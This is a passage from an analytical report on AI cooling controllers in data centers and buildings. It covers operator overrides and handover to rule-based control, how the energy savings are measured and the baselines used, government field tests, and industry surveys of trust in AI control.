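Advisory mode shows how the plant responds to the software's settings, which watching alone can't, but only for recommendations that the staff accept. Merck's staff could reject any recommendation they disliked, so the 16.2% saving came from both the software and their judgment. Under closed-loop control, staff no longer screen the recommendations, which may be another reason Merck's later savings were smaller. Rejected recommendations are also useful evidence, because each may point to a missing constraint.

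Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024) describes limits for the first months of closed-loop control that are much stricter than those the data center company has promised its customers. If a contract requires air at or below 80°F, for example, the alarm might go off at 78°F and the AI controller might have to keep the air below 76°F. Phaidra loosens the limits as the operators become more comfortable. In Phaidra's *AI controls support AI demand surge* (2024), a fictional operator's diary that draws on conversations with people in the industry, the condition for loosening them is a few months of stable control. The fictional operator also writes that the most efficient settings are usually near the limits, so the early period with strict limits tests safety better than it tests savings.

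A few months without trouble is weaker evidence than it looks. If incidents happen at random at an average rate of λ per month, the chance of seeing none in T months is

e^(−λT)

If incidents happen once a month on average, there is still a 5% chance of three months without one. Three quiet months therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one a month, and a quiet year rules out only rates above one every four months. Wider limits also let the software use settings it never tried during the quiet period.

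BCOOLER's alternating-day tests gave better evidence, and they made handing over control a daily routine.

### What happens at an override

At BCOOLER's test sites, the sequence of operations ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send settings, but the building management system did not apply them until someone at Trane flipped a switch.

When AI control ends, the sequence of operations chooses the setpoints again. The local controllers have been running all along, so a chiller gets its target from a different source, but the new target may be far from the old one. If the AI controller had set the chilled water to 47°F and the rules call for 42°F, the chiller would suddenly have to work much harder, and the rules might start a second chiller to help. Gamble and Gao describe a smooth handover that avoids such jumps, as does Phaidra. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

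The simplest way to do this is to ramp the setpoint. If it has to go from s₁ to s₂ over T minutes, its value t minutes after the override is

s(t) = s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × t / T

Over 20 minutes, the setpoint in this example would fall by a quarter of a degree per minute.

A PID controller's integral term may build up while the controller is on standby and can't correct the error. Engineers usually reset the term when the controller takes over, so that its first command matches the one already in effect.

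Ramping doesn't work for the number of machines running. If the AI controller was running three pumps and the rules require two, one pump has to stop. Frequent starts and stops damage chillers, so the rules may have to keep the AI controller's choice of chillers for an hour or two before changing it.

Merck's AI controllers kept receiving live data while they were off, so they could account for anything that had changed when staff turned them back on. The data from those hours was probably less useful for learning how to save energy, because a plant run by fixed rules rarely operates at new settings.

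BCOOLER could lose control of the plant automatically, but only a person could restore it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a short fault can leave the plant without AI control for a long time. If a sensor fails for five minutes at 8 p.m. on Friday and nobody restores AI control until 8 a.m. on Monday, the plant goes without it for 60 hours.

### Why plants leave AI control

A plant can leave AI control for several reasons, and most of them have little to do with the operators' opinion of the software:

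| Reason | Example | Who or what ends AI control | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Staff replace a pump | Operator | How much work the plant needs |
| Lost connection or bad sensor | A temperature reading drifts | Automatic check | The quality of the network and sensors |
| Broken constraint, or no valid action | Water gets too warm, or two limits conflict | Automatic check | Errors in the predictions or the constraints |
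| Disagreement | Staff are uncomfortable with a setting | Operator or supplier | Distrust, or a real fault that someone noticed |

Phaidra also returns the plant to local control if it detects a cyberattack.

Some of these exits from AI control are avoidable. For example, BCOOLER used a recent reading when the current one was briefly missing. Other exits were useful, because Luo and colleagues discovered some of their data problems only after BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

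The reasons for switching the software off can also be hard to tell apart. Phaidra's *Lessons from the NOC* (2025), a fictional account based on real conversations, mentions a sensor that had moved from a pipe to a cabinet. It kept sending data but was measuring something different. If an operator saw the resulting settings and switched the software off, the log might record a disagreement when the cause was a bad sensor.

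### What an 84% share can show

At Merck's average of 84% of the time under AI control, a plant would spend about 1,400 hours a year outside it. Phaidra mentions equipment updates, changes and additions as reasons for operators to take over, but does not say how much of that time each cause accounts for.

Two invented plants show why this figure can't measure trust:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
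| Hours under AI control | 7,360 | 7,360 |
| Hours off for maintenance and faults | 1,300 | 100 |
| Hours off because operators disagreed | 100 | 1,300 |
| Share of all hours under AI control | 84% | 84% |
| Share of hours when operators had a choice | 99% | 85% |

The last row excludes maintenance and faults, so it comes much closer to measuring trust. An average over several plants can hide even more, since three plants at 95% and one at 51% also average 84%.

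The yearly energy saving depends on how much of the time the software is on. If it is on 84% of the time and saves 16% while on, and the plant's energy use is typical during the time off, the yearly saving is 0.84 × 16%, or about 13%. For Merck this is only an illustration, because the 16% comes from the advisory trial.

The timing matters as well. Suppose a plant uses half its energy in cool weather, when the software saves 24%, and half in hot weather, when it saves 8%. The average is still 16%. If the software is off for 16% of the plant's energy use, the yearly saving depends on when:

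| When the software is off | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Only in hot weather | 14.7% |
| Evenly through the year | 13.4% |
| Only in cool weather | 12.2% |

The lowest figure may be the most realistic. BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and at low load, when a plant can also most easily spare a machine for maintenance.

### When the software withdraws

Operators sometimes end AI control without meaning to. In Phaidra's fictional account from 2025, the software keeps pausing in what look like normal conditions, and the staff suspect a bug. They realize that for months they have been switching off certain equipment by hand at low load, a habit so familiar that nobody had mentioned it. The software has been treating these changes as violations and pausing. The team adjusts the constraints, and the software adapts.

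We can't tell from fiction how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. Phaidra says, in describing its safety checks, that constraints can be wrong because operators have been changing the control strategy by hand, based on practical experience. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues also struggled to list every limit in advance.

A manual change that stays within the constraints does not necessarily have this effect. In Phaidra's fictional diary from 2024, a technician turns on a pump, and the software adjusts a valve to keep the pressure stable.

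Adding the operators' habit of switching off the equipment to the software's constraints ends the pauses, but it also makes the habit permanent. The constraint is justified if the habit protects the equipment, but it prevents the software from correcting a habit that wastes energy. Someone therefore has to find out why the operators switch the equipment off before changing the constraints.

### What happened in refineries

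Merck's 84% is ordinary for advanced process control. *Best practices improve control system performance*, published in Oil & Gas Journal in 2006, cited a Shell survey in which such software ran 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants that found 77%.

The journal's figures for how installations perform over time are more discouraging. About 25% fail within months, and another 40% fail within about three years with inadequate support and no monitoring. A further 25% keep running with reduced benefits, and only 10% improve. These figures look like rules of thumb, and the article goes on to present a case study of monitoring software.

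Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) reports that without regular maintenance, about 65% of projects are turned off in their second and third years. This may repeat the Oil & Gas Journal estimate rather than independently confirm it, since the Oil & Gas Journal article is among the listed sources and 25% and 40% add up to 65%.

BCOOLER's tests were too short to reveal such a decline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes them as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. BCOOLER's daily retraining should help when the model no longer matches the plant, which is a common problem, but it wouldn't make up for a new operator's lack of training or a sticking valve.

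Operators can also leave the software on but make it useless. In *Switching off*, Boder describes a refinery where operators had gradually tightened the limits on most flows, temperatures and pressures until the software had almost nothing left to adjust. Boder, who runs a consultancy for this kind of software, calls this the most common problem with such controllers.

The same could happen in a chiller plant. In Schwedler's example, running the tower fans at half speed saves 33 kW out of 294 kW at half load. If an operator raised the minimum fan speed to 100%, the plant would lose this saving, but the record would still show the software in control. A log of changed limits is therefore as important as a log of overrides.

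Some sites prevent this by letting operators only turn the software on or off and change essential limits. Boder sees an advantage in this, because an operator who dislikes the software has to switch it off, and the engineers then have to deal with the problem. But good operators have less room to use their own ideas. Most sites give operators more freedom.

Boder also attributes switch-offs to missing constraints, poor tuning and operators who missed the training because they were on leave. Some operators prefer to run the plant themselves. Operators also tend to switch off a large controller completely when only one part has a problem. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) adds that the software is sometimes unfairly blamed for an incident.

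### Watching operators take over

*Understanding your user* (Husøy, Enkerud and Graven, 2013) reports on visits to an offshore oil rig, three gas plants and a refinery in Norway and India. Two or three researchers spent three or four days in each control room. Several times they saw operators switch to manual control, bring the process back to a steadier state, and then return control to the software. The operators were clearly uncomfortable with what the software was doing but still wanted to use it afterwards.

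The researchers worked for ABB, which makes control systems. They do not report how many overrides there were, and they could not tell whether the software would have steadied the process without help.

For *Plant + Control System + Human* (2003), Krebsbach and Musliner visited more than five refineries and formally observed operations for more than a week. They found that operators typically turned advanced control off in abnormal situations. It could only be fully on or fully off, so an operator couldn't take over one part of the job and leave the rest to the software.

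One refinery case shows why operators need to be able to intervene. A controller kept a reactor hot by adding more hot catalyst whenever the temperature fell. Then a blower failed, and the reactor lost half its air. The temperature fell, but adding more catalyst would have made things worse. The official procedure was to enter an unusually low temperature setpoint so that the controller would stop adding it. This was a simple control loop, but a learning controller can also go wrong when something it doesn't measure changes.

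Krebsbach and Musliner also point out that optimizing software pushes a plant toward its limits, so operators may take over with little room for error. The same applies to chilled water. In a loop that holds 20,000 gallons and serves a load of 500 tons, the water warms by about 0.6°F per minute if the chillers stop. Water at 43°F would take just over three minutes to reach a limit of 45°F. If the AI controller had been running the water at 45°F to save energy, the operator would have no time to respond before the water reached the limit.

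### Field studies in buildings

The clearest independent count comes from Wheeler's *Performance of Energy Management Systems*, which covers older, rule-based systems in 11 schools and nine other buildings, mostly offices. Researchers compared energy bills from before and after installation, corrected them for the weather, surveyed the operators by phone, and visited 12 of the sites.

Operators at 14 of the 20 buildings said they seldom or never overrode the system. Savings averaged 13% per building, and results ranged from a 10% increase in energy use to a 29% reduction. Among the nine buildings that weren't schools, the four whose operators seldom or never changed the setpoints saved 24%. The average for all nine was 17.6%, so the other five must have averaged about 12%.

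The study can't show that the changes halved the savings. Buildings that people seldom used after hours also saved more, 22% compared with 14%, and operators have more reasons to change the settings in a building with irregular hours. The groups are also tiny, and the counts depend on what operators remembered and were willing to admit.

Utilivisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a more direct test, at a site where a power cut reset the controls and cleared all the forgotten overrides. After correction for the weather, the load on the chillers fell by 6% and the buildings' consumption fell by 8% to 25%. Utilivisor had helped optimize the original settings, so the result reflects well on its own work. An outage can also lower consumption in other ways, for example by shutting off equipment that nobody restarts.

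Software that controls only the chiller plant couldn't have caused the fall in chiller load. It can deliver 1,000 tons of cooling with less power, but it can't detect that an old override in one of the buildings is causing 60 of those tons.

Operators may not know what their overrides cost. *Behavioral strategies to bridge the gap between potential and actual savings* (Moezzi, Hammer and colleagues, 2014) studied California buildings, mainly offices, through interviews, a workshop and four case studies. Most of the operators said they did not regularly see energy bills. An operator who gets complaints about warm rooms but never sees the bill has good reason to leave an override in place.

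ASHRAE's *How users overriding smart thermostats affects energy performance* reports that overrides affect energy use less than people might expect, but it deals with homes, where an override affects one household rather than a whole plant.

### Correction or habit

The field studies are compatible with both views of overrides. Refinery operators stepped in when a process became unstable, while at Utilivisor's site, old overrides wasted energy long after anyone needed them. An override may start as a useful correction and become wasteful because nobody removes it.

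A careful operator might override good software because overheated servers can cost far more than the energy it saves. Suppose a cooling plant uses 1,000 kW under its old rules and the software saves 16%. Turning the software off for a day uses an extra 3,840 kWh, which costs $384 at 10 cents per kWh. If overheated servers would cost $1 million, the override is worthwhile when it removes a risk of failure greater than about 0.04%, so overriding can be the right decision even if nearly all overrides turn out to be unnecessary.

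If the operator forgets to turn the software back on and it stays off for 30 days, the cost rises to about $11,500. The override is then worth its cost only if the chance of the failure it prevents is more than 1%, though the danger may have passed on the first day. Limiting how long overrides last therefore makes more sense than discouraging them.

Fowler (2014), an engineer writing about ordinary building controls, proposed this kind of limit. Operators would get an override button that was easy to reach, and the override would expire after a set time, such as 24 hours. The system would also alert staff when equipment was not in automatic mode. Fowler stressed that operators must remain free to override the controls.

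An operator's override can safely expire automatically when the dispute is over a setpoint, but during maintenance expiry is dangerous because a pump could start while a technician is working on it. Expiry is also unsuitable for a broken sensor, which may still be broken after 24 hours. A plant that uses expiring overrides therefore has to record the reason for each one. Those records would also show how many of the hours outside AI control were due to maintenance and how many to operators' distrust of the AI.

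## How the energy savings are measured

A data center company can use records of overrides to determine when its AI controller was running, but not how much energy the controller saved. A saving is the difference between the energy a plant used and the energy it would have used under its old controls. Meters measure the energy used, but the other amount, called the *baseline*, has to be estimated because a plant can't run under both sets of controls at once. Whoever estimates it must then decide what to express the saving as a percentage of.

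### One saving, several percentages

Take a data center with a PUE of 1.5. For every unit of energy its computing equipment uses, another 0.5 goes to overhead. Suppose cooling accounts for 0.35 of that, with 0.10 going to the air handlers' fans and 0.25 to the chiller plant. An AI controller then cuts cooling energy by 20%, or 0.07 units. If the whole cut came from the fans, the supplier could truthfully publish any of these figures:

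| Denominator | Energy per unit of computing energy | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Air-handler fans | 0.10 | 70% |
| All cooling | 0.35 | 20% |
| All overhead | 0.50 | 14% |
| Whole site | 1.50 | 4.7% |

If a controller saves a fraction s of some part of the cooling, and that part uses c units per unit of computing energy, then

site saving = s × c / PUE

This formula also limits how much energy a cooling controller can save. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52. If cooling makes up 70% of the overhead, as Phaidra estimates, it uses about 24% of an average site's energy, and a controller could save no more than that.

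Some published claims exceed the ceiling. Siemens writes that its air-handler software could let Greenergy, a customer in the Baltics, cut "overall facility power consumption by up to 40%". Even if the software halved the cooling energy, a 40% overall cut would require cooling to take 80% of the site's energy, a PUE of at least 5. Siemens presents the site as one of the greenest in the region, so the 40% probably refers to cooling energy.

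Savings claims that look far apart can also be similar when converted to a share of the site's energy. *The impact of AI on data center operations (Part I)* (Smolaks, O'Brien and Bizo, 2024) lists what several startups say they can save. Phaidra claims 15% to 30% of a chiller plant's energy costs, which in the example above comes to 2.5–5% of the site's energy. Coolgradient, a Dutch company whose software only gives advice, claims 3,360 MWh a year in a 20 MW data center. That is an average of 384 kW, or 1.9% of the site's energy if it runs at full capacity. At half capacity it would be 3.8%, in the middle of Phaidra's range.

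Ratios such as kW/ton can improve while energy use rises. A plant that uses 500 kW to deliver 800 tons of cooling runs at 0.625 kW/ton. If it then uses 540 kW to deliver 900 tons, the ratio improves to 0.60 kW/ton, but the extra 100 tons may be going to rooms that are already cold enough. Uptime Institute describes Google's 2018 result as a cooling energy saving of up to 30%, but Google reported a 30% improvement in kW/ton. The two are equal only if the plants delivered the same amount of cooling with the AI as without it.

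PUE has a similar weakness. Suppose a site's servers draw 1,000 kW and everything else draws 500 kW. An AI controller lets the air get warmer, which saves 20 kW of cooling, but the fans inside the servers speed up and draw 30 kW more. The site now uses 1,510 kW instead of 1,500 kW, but its PUE has fallen from 1.50 to 1.47 because the servers' fans count as computing equipment. Donnellan and colleagues point out that PUE doesn't account for such trade-offs or for water use. They consider it suitable for tracking one site over time, but not for comparing a few sites.

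### Costs outside the test area

A test that covers only part of a building can miss costs in the rest of it. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated five cold days in a building where an advanced controller heated a quarter of the floor area. The controller let its zone cool, and the zone's heating cost fell 18%, from $10.17 to $8.34. But heat then flowed in from the rest of the building, raising heating costs there by $1.21, so the whole building saved only $0.62, or 1.5%.

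When energy prices change slowly, the error takes a simple form:

overstatement / true saving = α₁₂ / α₁₀

Here α₁₂ is the heat flow between the zone and its neighbors per degree of temperature difference, and α₁₀ is the same quantity for the zone and the outdoors. In the example they were 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the apparent saving was about three times the true one. For a zone with no outside walls, none of the apparent saving is real.

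In *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates When Controlling Only Part* (2026), the same two researchers simulated a winter in a two-story house with the controller on one floor. When electricity prices varied by time of day, the apparent saving was $103 and the true saving was $62. With a flat price, the apparent saving was $83 and the true saving was $29. Under the varying prices, part of the saving came from heating the floor when electricity was cheap, and that part was real.

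The reverse happens with cooling, where a room that gets warmer passes heat to its neighbors. This matters for office controllers that save energy by letting rooms warm up, but much less for a controller like BCOOLER, which supplied the same cooling with less power. Merck's trial had a related weakness, because Phaidra tested one of four plants on a shared water loop.

### Three kinds of baseline

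The simplest baseline is the plant's energy use before the software was installed. With this method, a mild summer, a drop in server load or a repair looks like a saving from the software. Repairs are a particular problem because preparing a plant for AI control often involves fixing sensors and valves, which would have helped the old controls too.

Engineers can correct for weather and load by fitting a formula to the earlier records, such as

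E = a + b × W + c × L

where E is the plant's energy use, W the wet-bulb temperature and L the cooling load. They then put in the weather and load from the period under AI control, and the saving is the predicted energy use minus the measured one. The formula can't correct for a repair, though, and it becomes unreliable in weather that the earlier records don't cover.

*Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reports that even the best building models often err by 15% or more. That error is about as large as the savings the models are used to measure. Suppose a model predicts that a plant would use 1,000 MWh without the software, and the plant uses 870 MWh with it, an apparent saving of 13%. If the prediction was off by 15%, the plant would have used either 850 or 1,150 MWh without the software. In the first case the software increased energy use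 by 2%, and in the second it saved 24%.

A company can also extrapolate a modeled saving into a much larger headline figure. The startup FLUIX (2026), whose software controls the cooling at the TenHats data center in Tennessee, reported a modeled saving of 0.4 MWh a day, or about 17 kW, and a fall in PUE from 1.36 to 1.27. These figures imply that the computing equipment drew less than 200 kW, in a data center built for 2 MW. FLUIX then applied the same percentage to a full data center and estimated that this would free up to 130 kW, which it valued at $470,000 to $500,000 a year in extra capacity to rent out. At 10 cents per kWh, the modeled saving at the current load is worth about $15,000 a year in electricity.

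FLUIX calls the larger figure a projection and plans to test its software at full load. The percentage saved may well be smaller at full load, as BCOOLER's was at high load. TenHats, the customer, has signed a contract to keep the software in control, which is better evidence that it found the software useful.

The third method is to alternate between the AI controller and the old rules, as DeepMind, Google and Trane did. Both then run in the same season on the same equipment, so a repair helps both. But each takes over the building in the condition the other left it. If the AI controller lets the building warm up on Monday, the old rules have to remove that heat on Tuesday. Luo and colleagues limited this effect by leaving out the hours just after each handover.

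Alternating also takes time. If a plant's daily energy use varies by a standard deviation σ after correction for weather and load, and each controller runs for n days, the standard error of the difference is roughly

σ × √(2/n)

With σ at 15%, a test with 45 days for each controller measures the saving to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is enough to distinguish a 9% saving from zero. With seven days each, the margin is about 16 points, and a 9% saving could easily be due to chance.

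*Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues, 2012) proposed ways to check whether measured differences between control schemes are statistically significant, but few researchers report the uncertainty in their results. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings, only 9% of which gave confidence intervals.

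### How well the plant ran before

The measured saving can depend as much on the condition of the old controls as on the quality of the new ones. For example, a cooling plant might draw an average of 1,000 kW under neglected rules, 880 kW after an engineer retunes them, and then 790 kW under an AI controller. The saving is 21% compared with the neglected rules but 10% compared with the retuned ones, because 120 kW of the reduction came from retuning.

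Both percentages are correct, but they measure savings against different baselines. An owner deciding whether to buy the software needs the 10%, because the owner could retune the existing rules instead. But retuned rules can become outdated again within a few years. If the software adapts and the rules don't, its advantage will grow, and a three-month test is too short to show this.

The Trane sites and Merck's plants, whose rules had recently been improved, were at one end of this range, and Evoque's overcooled building near Chicago was at the other.

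### Tests by the US government

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, tests new building technology with the help of national laboratories. It pays the energy bills and doesn't sell the products. Of its four relevant tests, two involved machine learning and two involved more conventional software for optimizing chiller plants, but all four had the same measurement problems.

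The first test, at a courthouse in St. Louis in 2012, went badly enough that GSA did not release the findings. *Optimization of Variable Speed Chiller Plants* (Hail, Hatley and Underhill, 2016) reports that the researchers had problems with both the study design and the technology. The software saved energy, but not enough to justify its cost, which included about $20,000 a year for remote monitoring and support. Staff then noticed that the chillers kept switching on and off, and that this stopped only when they turned the software off. They stopped using the software for fear of damaging the chillers.

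The most impressive figure came from the second test, at a courthouse complex in Montgomery, Alabama, where a Siemens system cut the chiller plant's energy use by an estimated 35%, from 1,496 to 973 MWh a year. GSA had installed the system before anyone measured a baseline, so Hail and colleagues, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recreated one by running the plant the old way for two periods of two weeks. They put the uncertainty at 10.8 percentage points either way, with 80% confidence. At the more usual 95% confidence, the range would be roughly 18% to 52%.

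The 35% also includes savings from new hardware. The installation added variable-speed drives to the pumps and tower fans, while the recreated baseline had the chilled-water pumps running at constant speed. The new sensors helped as well. GSA's *Chiller Plant Control Optimization System* (2016) describes how staff saw that two chillers with similar loads had very different efficiencies and traced the difference to a faulty bearing in a cooling tower fan. The package cost $310,000 and would pay for itself in about seven years at local electricity prices. GSA was satisfied enough to install the system in eight more chiller plants (GSA, 2018).

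The third test covered machine-learning software from Prescriptive Data, which decided when to start air handlers in the morning and when to slow their fans. GSA and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory tried it at four federal buildings. The pandemic had emptied the offices and changed the ventilation rules, so the researchers modeled the savings instead of measuring them. GSA's *EMIS with Automated System Optimization* (2022) reports savings of 11% of whole-building energy at a courthouse in Austin and 5% at a more efficient building in Dallas. At a building in Maryland, the software saved 8% of fan energy. At the fourth building, in Washington, the midday fan control had persistent programming problems.

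At local energy prices, neither of the two Texas buildings saved enough to pay for the subscription:

| | Austin | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost saved per year | $23,822 | $7,343 |
| Subscription per year | $25,100 | $25,311 |
| Installation | $42,925 | $37,082 |

Staff said automatic control made the buildings easier to run, and 20 of 21 people polled wanted to keep the dashboard that came with the software. GSA advised fixing any control problems before giving such software control of a building. Fixing them first would also make the measured saving smaller.

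GSA tested the technology again, now under the name Nantum AI, at a courthouse in Las Vegas, this time also using it to limit peaks in electricity demand. The software predicted the peaks with machine learning and responded according to fixed rules. GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) reports a 4.3% saving in whole-building energy compared with 2021. In three simulated requests from the electric utility, the software cut demand by an average of 8%. The test of daily peak control was inconclusive because there was too little usable data.

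Occupants were less comfortable. Temperatures drifted too far, complaints about heat and cold increased, and at one point the airflow was so low that the air felt muggy. Staff had to override the software and eventually asked GSA to disable it. Some of the 4.3% saving may therefore have come from providing less cooling rather than cooling more efficiently. The courthouse was also already very efficient, which left less to save. Khabbazi and colleagues estimate that heating, cooling and ventilation use about 57% of building energy worldwide, so 4.3% of a typical building's energy would be about 7.5% of the energy the software could affect.

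### The main results side by side

| Site | Saving | Percentage of what | Baseline | Length of test | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centers | Around 30% | Power per ton of cooling | Before AI control | Nine months | Google |
| University campus and commercial building | 9% and 13% | Chiller plant energy | Retuned rules, on alternate days | Three months each | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
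| Merck, one plant of four | 16.2% | Plant's energy use | Sequence of operations | One month | Phaidra |
| Evoque data center, Chicago area | 30% | Fan power | Before installation | Three months | Evoque |
| Digital Realty data center, Los Angeles area | 37% | Fan power | Same day, without the software | Two hours each | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Vigilent |
| Two server rooms in China | 14–21% | Air-handler energy | Conventional control, partly in another season | Over 2,000 hours | The controller's developers |
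| TenHats data center, Tennessee | 6.6% | Whole site (PUE) | Model | Several months | FLUIX |
| Courthouse complex, Montgomery | 35% | Chiller plant energy | Old controls, recreated later | Seven and a half months | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory |
| Federal buildings in Austin and Dallas | 11% and 5% | Whole-building energy | Model | Modeled year | GSA and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory |
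| Courthouse, Las Vegas | 4.3% | Whole-building energy | 2021 records | Not given | GSA and the National Laboratory of the Rockies |

The three lowest figures are percentages of a whole building's or site's energy use. Of the two highest, one covers fans alone and the other covers a package that included new drives. Ranking the results by percentage is therefore a poor way to judge whose software is best. Only the alternating-day tests at the campus and the commercial building compared two controllers under similar conditions for months.

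### What a buyer can expect

The best available average for commercial buildings is a saving of 15% of heating and cooling energy, from a review by Khabbazi and colleagues. They judged that 71% of the papers they reviewed used methods that might give unreliable estimates of savings. Commercial tests that controlled part of a building reported average energy savings of 27%, and tests of whole buildings 13%. The 15% average comes from the 28 of 154 commercial tests that had a measured baseline, covered most or all of a building and lasted at least a week.

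For a data center whose cooling already runs on reasonable rules, a sensible first guess is therefore that AI control would save 10–15% of cooling energy. At the average PUE, with cooling at 70% of the overhead, that is 2.4–3.6% of the site's energy. A data center that draws 10 MW in total would save 240–360 kW, worth about $210,000–$315,000 a year at 10 cents per kWh.

The first guess could be far off for any particular site. Even among the tests that the reviewers considered reliable, including those in homes, results ranged from a slight increase in energy use to a 60% saving. In August 2026, Uptime Institute warned that published double-digit savings may be a poor guide to what data center companies can achieve at their own facilities. The published sites are also not a random sample, because companies have more reason to announce a success than a failure. Smolaks (2025) notes in *Lack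 of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* that large cloud and data center companies run some of the most advanced pilots, because they can repeat a success at many sites. A smaller company may have worse data and fewer engineers.

Small errors in measured savings can also reverse the decision to buy. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory calculated that the Prescriptive Data software would save more than its subscription cost in 322 of 504 federal buildings at a 10% saving, but in only 90 at a 5% saving. Most of the tests in the table can't reliably distinguish a 5% saving from a 10% one.

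A buyer can learn more from a test at its own site. The buyer should first fix faulty equipment and retune the existing control rules, then alternate between the rule-based and AI controllers for several months that include hot weather, measuring the energy used by the whole cooling system. A contract could tie the supplier's fee to the result if both sides agree before the test on the baseline and the denominator of the savings percentage.

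The size of the saving also determines how much risk is worth taking. In the earlier example of a 1,000 kW cooling plant, a 16% saving justified a daily risk of up to about 0.04% of a $1 million failure. If the software saves only 4%, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.01%. Operators who doubt the supplier's percentage therefore have good reason to demand stronger proof that the software is safe. An alternating test would let them compare alarms as well as energy use under each controller, though a few months would be too short to reveal a failure that happens once in several years.

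## How far operators trust the software

The best-known evidence on how much people in the industry would leave to AI comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and advises the companies that run them. The institute has asked about trust in AI in its annual survey since 2022, but not always in the same way.

### The yes-or-no question

Uptime Institute (2024) reports that 76% of survey respondents in 2022 would "trust artificial intelligence (AI) to make operational decisions in a data center", assuming it was adequately trained on historic data. The share fell to 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024.

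Between 502 and 557 people answered each year, so some of the movement could be chance. If shares p₁ and p₂ of n₁ and n₂ people say yes in two different years, the 95% margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The margin here is about 6 percentage points. The 12-point fall from 2022 to 2023 is well outside it. The next fall, of 6 points, is right at its edge, but the total fall of 18 points is far too large to be chance.

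Most respondents still said they would trust AI each time they were asked. Uptime nevertheless called operators "distrustful" of AI's ability to make reliable operational decisions in a press release (Business Wire, 2023), although 64% said that year that they would trust it.

It is less clear what kind of AI the respondents had in mind. Someone who pictured software that adjusts chillers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 may have pictured a chatbot a year later. Uptime Institute partly blames the decline on well-publicized failures of generative AI, and adds that people often ignore the good results of simpler models in industry. Chris Brown, Uptime's chief technology officer, similarly said in FOSS Force's *Will Generative AI Be the Robot Running the Data Center?* that generative AI does most things well but is sometimes "spectacularly wrong". A chatbot's mistakes are poor evidence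 of how often a cooling controller goes wrong.

### The list of tasks

Uptime Institute (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a list. Respondents now choose the tasks, if any, for which they would "allow AI to make operational decisions in a data center", again assuming adequate training. There were 630 answers in 2025 and 613 in 2026. The last column applies the same formula as before:

| Task | 2025 | 2026 | Change (points) | Margin of error |
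|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% | −2 | ±5.0 |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% | −5 | ±5.2 |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% | 0 | ±5.5 |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% | −4 | ±5.2 |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% | +3 | ±4.6 |
| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% | +2 | ±4.0 |
| None of these | 6% | 9% | +3 | ±2.9 |

Trust fell for three of the six tasks and rose for two, although Donnellan and colleagues write that it declined across most uses. None of these changes is larger than its margin of error, and the fall from 35% to 31% for controlling equipment could easily be chance. The share who would allow none of the tasks rose by slightly more than the margin, but the published percentages are rounded, so the unrounded rise could be anything from 2 to 4 points. The margins also understate the uncertainty, because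 they assume a random sample and these respondents chose to take part.

The 58% from 2024 and the 35% from 2025 can't be compared to show a fall in trust, because the questions measure different things. A person who said yes in 2024 may have been thinking of alarms, and in 2025 could choose alarms and leave out setpoints. For the same reason, comparing the 58% with the 94% who chose at least one task in 2025 doesn't show a rise in trust.

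The wording may also have lowered the figure for controlling equipment. Donnellan and colleagues describe this task as choosing setpoints within predefined ranges, which is how the commercial controllers work, but the answer shown to respondents seems to have mentioned only control of equipment, with setpoints as an example. Some people who rejected it might accept a controller with fixed limits and an override button. Others may not have selected it because they saw little benefit, so Uptime Institute goes too far in concluding that most respondents consider such software an unacceptable risk.

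### Lower expectations

Respondents' expectations of AI have changed more clearly than their answers about tasks. The share who expected AI to lower the risk of human error fell from 55% in 2024 to 51% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. The latest drop, 11 points, is twice its 5.5-point margin of error. The share who expected AI to make their facility more efficient fell from 58% to 52%, just outside the margin. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that respondents were reacting to repeated reports of AI errors in other business software.

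The 2026 survey did not specify a type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues write that few organizations have experience with AI made for data centers, and they expect the answers to change a good deal once people have used it. The respondents included senior executives, IT managers and design engineers. The survey therefore mostly measures what people in the industry expect of AI, and is weaker evidence about the operators who would work with a controller every day.

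Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026) covers 458 suppliers, service providers and engineering firms. Three in four respondents said at least some of their customers hesitated to deploy AI because of concerns about data quality. Some 37% offered AI features and another 25% were developing them. The other 38% had no plans to do so, and low customer demand was one of their main reasons.

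A supplier with only one hesitant customer in fifty would count as having "at least some", and the question covered no other reason for hesitating. In Uptime's main survey, an average of more than 90% of data center respondents were very or mostly confident in their operational data. Both results can be true, because readings good enough for an operator may not be good enough for a controller. An experienced operator can ignore a sensor that is stuck on one value, but the engineers at BCOOLER's test sites had to find such faults and write checks for them.

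### Who answers for an outage

Smolaks lists a lack of accountability among the common objections to AI in data centers. An operator who hands over control may be blamed for a failure and usually gets no share of the savings. In the earlier example of a 1,000 kW cooling plant, a 16% saving is worth about $140,000 a year at 10 cents per kWh. If overheated servers would cost $1 million, the company gains on average as long as the software adds less than a 14% chance of that failure each year, but from the operator's point of view even a 1% chance is too high.

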